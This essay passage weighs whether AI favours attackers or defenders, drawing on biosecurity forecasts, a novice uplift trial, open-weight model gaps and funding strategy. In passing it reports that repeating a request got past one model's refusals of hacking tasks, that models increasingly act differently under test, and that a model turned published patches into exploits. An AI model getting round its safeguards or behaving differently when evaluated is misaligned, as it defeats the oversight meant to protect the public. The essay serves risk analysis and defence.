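The evidence in biology is even more one-sided, with far fewer incidents to learn from. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent a year. The experts' median rose to 1.5 percent when they were asked to suppose that AI had matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

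Most of the experts, forecasting in their own field, thought AI wouldn't reach that level until after 2030. When researchers gave the test to OpenAI's o3 model, they found that it had done so by April 2025, at least five years earlier than those experts expected.

Their forecast of the effect is almost impossible to check, because ten years without such an epidemic would be likely whether or not the forecast is right. The chance of ten such years is 97 percent if the annual risk is 0.3 percent, and 86 percent if it is 1.5 percent.

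The experts also came close to forecasting the balance between offense and defense. They thought that two defenses people already knew how to build, mandatory screening of DNA orders and stronger safeguards on AI models, would together lower the risk to 0.4 percent a year, canceling most of the added danger. This estimate is also hard to score, but it is more practical for a funder than a verdict on AI as a whole.

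AI companies had to make release decisions without good forecasts. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Being unable to rule out a danger is a weaker claim than finding one, but it can be a good reason for caution when the possible harm is this large.

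### The trial with 153 novices

The best direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

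About 5 percent of the people with AI completed the core set of laboratory tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those without it. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Written tests had suggested that AI would help more. In one of Anthropic's own trials in 2025, people who used its Claude Opus 4 model to write plans scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Evidently, knowing the steps of a laboratory procedure doesn't help beginners much in carrying them out.

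But the trial can't show that AI gave no help. The percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so a single person could have changed the result. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for AI's effect on the completion rate runs from a decrease of 9 percentage points to an increase of 6, which would nearly double the rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling, the trial would have needed about 640 people.

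The participants with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the data and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect on novices in mid-2025, but only weak evidence against a modest one.

Companies have released much more capable models since then. The trial also didn't test trained biologists, who might gain more because they can already do the manual work, or less because they already know most of what a model would tell them. Paid volunteers may not try as hard or for as long as someone determined to cause harm.

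A larger trial with today's models would still not measure how much AI helps defenders. AI may help them design vaccines and notice outbreaks, but as with software patches, a faster first step is useful only if the later steps keep up. Moderna finalized the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorized it 11 months later. AI could have sped up the design by at most two days, but if it had shortened the clinical trials or the building of factories by three months, it could have saved a great many lives.

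### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it measures well | What it misses about the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks, such as the virology test or Zero Energy | What a model can do alone, soon after its release | The other side, and whether people can turn the ability into results |
| Uplift trials, such as Hong and colleagues' | How much a model changes what people achieve | The other side, rare experts, and any model released after the trial |
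| Incident data, such as the NCSC's counts | What happens when both sides act | Failed attempts, hidden breaches, and what would have happened without AI |

Benchmarks are fast and cheap to run, so they are usually the only evidence about the newest models. But Bengio and colleagues note that models increasingly distinguish between a test and real use, which means a test could miss a dangerous ability.

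Incident data is useful because it reflects what defenders do as well as what attackers do, but biology has too few incidents to analyze. Cybersecurity has plenty, and they help check alarming benchmark results. In the year to August 2026, while AI models were improving very quickly, most successful attacks on British organizations still used known flaws, stolen passwords and deception. Constantin reports that 88 percent of incidents at large organizations began in one of four ordinary ways, such as phishing.

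This is somewhat reassuring, but it may only mean that attackers haven't needed anything better yet. If most targets are easy to breach with existing methods, the absence of more advanced attacks isn't evidence that defenses are strong.

### Does measuring an early version count as judging in advance?

Testing a model before its release meets the requirement that a judgment come early enough to act on, at least for the company deciding whether to release it. It also avoids much of the Collingridge dilemma, since the tester doesn't have to imagine what the technology will do.

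Testing a technology that exists is a different skill from predicting what one will do before anyone has built it. When Stanley Baldwin predicted in 1932 that the bomber would always get through, he had no radar to test, as engineers did in 1935.

An early version also has to resemble the later one to be a useful guide. Large drones did not resemble the small ones that came to matter in Ukraine. AI is difficult to judge from early versions because it changes so quickly. The three models in the Zero Energy test all came out between July and November 2026. A tester who had only GPT-5.6 Sol would have reported that AI couldn't take over the network, and that report would have been badly out of date a few months later. The NCSC now tells organizations that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably obsolete.

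A tester can partly overcome this problem by combining a measurement with a trend. Freely downloadable models have trailed the best ones by about four to six months, so the NCSC expects models with similar hacking skills to become freely available during 2027. This forecast is sensible and gives a hospital a date to work toward, but it doesn't predict whether attackers or defenders will gain more when those models arrive.

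The slow steps in defense may be easier to forecast than the abilities of AI models. Someone who knew in 2024 that hospitals take weeks to install patches and that vaccines take months to test could have predicted, without guessing which models would exist in 2027, that AI that only speeds up discovery would help defenders less than its inventors hoped. That prediction would be wrong if AI could also test and install patches safely. Martin reports that Britain is spending £60 million on the first phase of a national network of AI agents meant to detect and block attacks.

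## Can a defense-first strategy for AI work without reliable forecasts?

Nobody has a scored track record of judging whether new technologies favor attackers or defenders, so a funder who wants to back defensive AI has to act on judgments that may well be wrong. Whether this is reasonable depends largely on how much harm a wrong judgment would do.

### How sure a funder has to be

Suppose that backing a technology does an amount of good B if it favors defense and an amount of harm H if it doesn't. If p is the chance that it favors defense, backing it does more good than harm on average when

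p × B > (1 − p) × H

which is the same as

p > H / (B + H)

The funder has to be more than 50 percent sure that a technology favors defense if the possible harm and benefit are equal, and more than 80 percent sure if the harm would be four times the benefit.

The formula is only an illustration. It assumes that a technology either favors defense or doesn't, and it leaves out the cost of the project, what else the money could buy, and what other people would build anyway. If there is a 90 percent chance that a competitor would release the same tool on the same day, the funder's decision makes only a tenth as much difference, for better or worse, although the required confidence stays the same.

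The p in the formula is the chance that a technology judged defensive really is defensive, which is also different from the forecaster's success rate. Suppose that 30 out of 100 proposed technologies favor defense, and that an expert classifies 80 percent of each kind correctly. The expert will call 24 of those 30 defensive, but also 14 of the other 70. The chance that a technology is defensive when the expert says so is therefore 24 out of 38, or 63 percent. That is enough if the harm and benefit are equal, but much too low if the harm would be four times the benefit.

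The size of the harm is also hard to estimate. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) describes the 1954 Castle Bravo test, in which the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. They were estimating the direct effect of their own device. If a funder thinks the possible harm equals the benefit, but it is actually two and a half times as large, the confidence the funder needs rises from 50 to 71 percent.

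### Projects that do little harm if they fail

A funder can manage with poor forecasts by choosing projects for which H is close to zero. If an air filter turns out to be useless against the next virus, the funder has only wasted some money. Such a project is worth backing if p × B is more than its cost. For example, a $1 million project that would do $5 million of good needs more than a 20 percent chance of working.

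In cybersecurity, a tool that tests updates and installs them safely on hospital machines helps defenders and gives attackers little, because attackers want the hospital to stay out of date. It still carries some risk, since hackers can take over the update system itself. In 2020, Russian hackers hid malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed them. Even so, deciding to build this tool requires a much less confident forecast than deciding to build one that finds new software flaws.

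*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research nonprofit Forethought, proposes a broader version of this strategy. It recommends speeding up AI applications that help people anticipate problems, cooperate, or deal with particular risks. Its examples include AI forecasting systems, automated negotiation, and automated research on alignment, which means getting AI to do what people intend. Funders could prepare the data for these tools now and remove obstacles to adoption, so that people can use each tool as soon as AI is good enough. They could also persuade whoever controls large amounts of computing power to set some aside for these uses.

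Like Sandberg, Forethought counts it as an advantage that one funder can often act alone, whereas delaying a dangerous application may require wide agreement. But some of these tools have broad uses. A system that forecasts wars accurately would help a government plan a surprise attack as well as avoid one. Backing it means betting that most people with better forecasts will use them well. This may be a good bet, but making it takes much more foresight than judging whether an air filter favors defense.

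### Releasing in stages

A funder or company can also reduce the harm by starting small and stopping if things go badly. Suppose again that the harm would be four times the benefit, and that a trial does only a tenth of the full harm. The required confidence then depends on how often the trial reveals the problem:

| Kind of release | Average harm if the technology favors attackers, as a multiple of the benefit | Required confidence |
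|---|---|---|
| All at once | 4 | 80% |
| In stages, and the trial reveals the problem half the time | 2.2 | 69% |
| In stages, and the trial always reveals the problem | 0.4 | 29% |

These figures leave out false alarms and the benefits lost by delaying a good technology. They also hold only if the company can take the technology back, which depends on how it was released. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can add safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. It can do none of this for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

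In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it published the weights in November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company had removed hacking data first. Once Moonshot published the weights, it could no longer change its mind about releasing them.

Safeguards trained into an open-weight model do little to make up for this, since users can usually train them out again. They may not even need to retrain the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused hacking tasks, but repeating the request a few times was enough to get past the refusals.

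A trial can also produce misleading evidence. If a company gives a model only to trusted security teams, it will learn a lot about how the model helps defenders but very little about how criminals would use it. Patient attackers may wait for the full release, so the trial would miss them. And if a technology helps attackers at first and defenders later, as better tools for finding flaws do in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a company that stops at the first bad result could abandon it just before it starts to help defenders.

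### Spreading bets

Backing many projects makes the result less dependent on any one forecast. Suppose each project has a 60 percent chance of favoring defense, and a project that favors offense does as much harm as one that favors defense does good. A funder who backs one project has a 40 percent chance of doing more harm than good. With ten independent projects, the chance drops to about 17 percent.

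Ten tools that find software flaws could all fail for the same reason, so a better mix might include a tool that installs patches, a service that restores hospital records from backups, and a program that replaces old medical scanners.

Spreading bets doesn't help if the average project does harm. If the harm is four times the benefit, ten projects that each have a 60 percent chance of helping do ten times as much expected damage as one. Spreading bets is also a bad way to handle catastrophic risks. If each of ten projects has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one is almost 10 percent. The strategy therefore works best for projects whose worst likely result is wasted money.

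### Giving defenders a head start

A company with a powerful new model can let defenders use it before attackers have anything as good. It can do this without knowing which side the model would favor if everyone had it.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why such a period should exist. Chips and training methods keep improving, so the same money buys a better model each year. They distinguish two effects:

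- The access effect means that reaching a given level of ability gets cheaper, so more people can afford it.
- The performance effect means that a developer with a fixed budget can build a better model than before.

The companies that spend the most reach each new ability first, including dangerous ones. By the time a smaller developer catches up with one of their models, they usually have a better one, which they can use to find and fix the flaws that attackers would exploit with the weaker model.

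The price of training can fall quickly. Pilz and colleagues report that training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved about every six months. At that rate, someone with a thousandth of the leader's budget could afford the same training after about ten halvings, or five years.

A five-year head start would be very useful, but attackers don't have to train their own models. They can steal one, or download one as soon as any well-funded developer publishes its weights. The length of the head start therefore depends mostly on how far the best open-weight model is behind the best closed one.

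In October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated this gap for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on an index of cybersecurity skills (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and its GPT-5.5 162 in April. The best closed models had since reached 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

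In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) similarly estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had roughly held. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the gap in general ability at only 93 days.

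| Estimate | Open-weight model | What it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Models from February | 4 months |
| AISI, July, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June) | A model from November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Models from March and April | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December, simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June) | About 5 months |

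The estimates aren't quite comparable, because Lee and Barry counted back from the date of their comparison, while AISI compared the dates when companies released the models. Still, the estimates suggest that a defender who gets the best closed model on the day it comes out has a head start of about half a year.

### Who gets the restricted models

Anthropic has been trying to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software. In June it released the next model in two versions (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Everyone could use Fable 5, but a weaker model answered questions on some risky topics instead. A small group of security teams and infrastructure companies got Mythos 5, the same model with some of the safeguards removed.

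Anthropic widened access in November. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification program.

This lets Anthropic respond to evidence by changing the safeguards or removing a user, without deciding whether the model favors offense. But Anthropic must judge applicants correctly, and the safeguards must hold. Fable and Mythos are the same model underneath, so an attacker who gets around the safeguards doesn't need to wait for an open-weight version. A small hospital that never applies gets no head start from Mythos, though it may benefit when its suppliers use the model.

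Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June that this effort was already too late because it was no longer possible to keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious people. That is probably right over a few years, but defenders need only a delay to get a head start, and they can do a lot in six months if they are ready.

### What defenders can do in half a year

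Half a year is plenty of time to fix one flaw. Anthropic found that developers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had discovered. If a hospital then takes another 32 days to install the patch, the whole process takes about a month and a half.

The number of flaws is a bigger problem. A volunteer who maintains a piece of software alone and fixes one serious flaw every two weeks would need a year and a half to fix 40. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the maintainers of open-source software by late May, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

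That count came early, since developers normally get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. But progress was still slow months later. Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public records in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, a September analysis for the security company VulnCheck. Anthropic had found 26,153 possible flaws, and about 10 percent had reached maintainers. Its list showed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard showed 421. Even at the higher rate, maintainers would fix about 550 in six and a half months.

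Many of the 26,153 findings are minor or mistaken, so this doesn't mean that 98 percent of the danger would remain. Companies that control their own code did much better at fixing flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

A funder could therefore make a head start more useful by paying people to check reports, write patches and help hospitals install them. Defenders can also take precautions that don't depend on any particular patch. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, multi-factor authentication and good records of network activity. These steps are worth taking whether AI favors attackers or defenders.

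It is hard to know how much the first head start achieved. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. His evidence was that Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable, and that little had visibly changed more than a month later. After a wave of serious flaws in October, he wrote that he still mostly held this view but was nervous about it.

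His evidence doesn't settle the question. GLM-5.3 scored a little below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, and it came out after defenders had spent months patching. The weeks after its release were quiet, which could mean that the head start worked or that nobody needed it.

Pilz and colleagues identify conditions in which a head start is much less useful. The gap shrinks if the best models stop getting noticeably better, although the leaders could still run many more copies. In some fields, even a much better model may not be enough. Their example is an AI that predicts protein shapes, which might not easily find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one had helped design. A six-month head start may also be too short in biology, given how long vaccine trials take.

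### Attackers can reuse defensive work

Defensive work can reveal weaknesses to attackers. Firefox's developers publish the code for security fixes before the finished update reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave such fixes to the AI model GLM-5.3, which turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. A user only had to visit a malicious website for the attacker to copy files from the user's computer.

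The same fixes still protect everyone who installs the update, so the sensible response is to deliver them sooner after publishing the code. A funder should include reuse in the formula's harm term, and only some tools will then be worth funding.

Nielsen makes a deeper version of the objection, writing in a passage quoted by the blogger Nottingham that "a deep enough understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use". He compares making a powerful AI system safe to making matches that are safe for fire. This is a good argument against expecting any general scientific advance to stay defensive. It applies much less to a particular product, such as an air filter or a backup service, because an attacker who understands perfectly how the product works still gains little from someone else having it.

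### Safety research can speed up dangerous AI

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that much alignment work speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities, even when the researchers mean well. He thinks the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it would give people, even if they kept control of it. An AI that reliably does what it is told is more useful to terrorists as well as doctors, and easier to sell. For example, safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers. OpenAI used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which set off a race among AI companies.

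Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that some applications, such as automated negotiation, are peripheral to progress in AI. That seems right for negotiation, but the argument is much weaker for automated alignment research, because an AI that can run experiments on making models safe can probably also run experiments on making them more powerful.

Safety work can still be worth funding even if it also speeds up dangerous AI. If a project makes a safety method available 12 months sooner and dangerous AI two months sooner, people gain ten more months to use the method before dangerous AI arrives. But the funder has to judge which of the two the project will speed up more, and nobody has much of a track record of doing that either.

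Nielsen's own approach puts more weight on incentives. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), he recasts alignment as the problem of getting the values and institutions of a liberal society, including the market, to favor safer technology. A liability law could help do this, for example. If AI companies have to pay for the damage their products do, they have a reason to find out which products are dangerous, and the government doesn't have to forecast it. However, liability protects least against the worst risks, because a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

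### Money can follow the label without proof

If funders pay more for defensive technology, companies have a reason to call their products defensive. This makes it harder for funders to identify the products that are defensive, even if their experts are as accurate as before. In the earlier example, 30 out of 100 candidates were defensive, and a technology that the expert approved had a 63 percent chance of being defensive. If the money attracts so many doubtful applicants that only 10 in 100 are defensive, that chance falls to 31 percent.

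In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move". He complained that developers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of flaws that attackers could still use, but withholding them made its claims hard to check. Garrity later compared severity ratings for the same flaws and found that Anthropic's model had rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent.

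Moonshot's claim to have reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills has a similar problem. AISI found that the model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. It might have done even better with the hacking data, but a hospital defending itself cares mainly about what the model can still do.

Funders can partly solve this by paying for results. A grant for a patching tool could depend on how many hospitals install updates sooner, with an independent auditor checking the figures. For disasters too rare to measure this way, funders could pay for results in tests, such as how much of a harmless virus a filter removes from the air.

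### A correct judgment can still mislead

The argument so far has assumed that shifting the balance toward defense is good, but such a shift can reduce welfare in the model that Bressler, Trager and Dafoe present in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*. Two countries each decide how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. As offense gets stronger, their welfare first falls and then rises again.

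When defense is very strong, a small army is enough to deter an attack, so keeping the peace costs little. As offense gets stronger, each country has to spend more on arms to keep the peace. This extra spending is greatest when attacking and defending are about equally easy, because a slightly larger army then makes the most difference to who wins. Wars at this point are also long and destructive. When offense is very strong, war is likely but quick, and the winner no longer has a rival to arm against.

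In the simplest version of the model, each country has resources worth 1 a year and spends a on arms. The two also share something worth V. Averaged over time, their payoffs are

peace = 1 − a + V/2

war = (1 − d)(1 − a) + p × [V − c + d(1 + L)]

Here d is how much a country values next year compared with this year, p is its chance of winning, c is the yearly cost of the war to the winner, and L is the yearly value of the loser's territory. The loser gets nothing after the war. The table uses invented numbers, with V = 0.2, d = 0.9, L = 0.5 and an even chance of winning any war:

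| Balance | Outcome | Arms spending (a) | Cost of war (c) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defense | Peace | 0.05 | None | 1.05 |
| Even | Peace | 0.40 | None | 0.70 |
| Even | War | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Strong offense | War | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

Even if a forecaster correctly predicts that a new technology will help defenders, a government could make things worse by backing it. If offense is already very strong, a moderate shift toward defense could replace a short war with a long one or with an expensive arms race. A funder therefore has to know the current balance between offense and defense as well as which way a technology will shift it.

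Bressler and colleagues find historical examples in Japan and China. Japan's warlords fought for more than a century because none could conquer and hold much territory. Then three leaders united the country with better organization and new weapons, and a long peace followed. In China, the state of Qin ended more than 250 years of war by conquering its rivals in nine years.

The model is a poor reason to help attackers. The payoff of 0.82 is an average of 1.54 for the winner and 0.09 for the loser. It measures what countries get, not what happens to the people in them. Bressler and colleagues stress that strong defense is the best case and that leaders have often started wars they wrongly expected to be short, such as Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941. The gain in the model also comes from one ruler taking over everything, which Buterin wants defensive technology to prevent.

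It applies even less to criminals and terrorists. A ransomware gang that breaks into a hospital doesn't take it over and end the conflict, and someone who releases a virus doesn't bring about a long peace. But if governments use AI mainly against each other, a funder can't assume that every step toward defense is an improvement.
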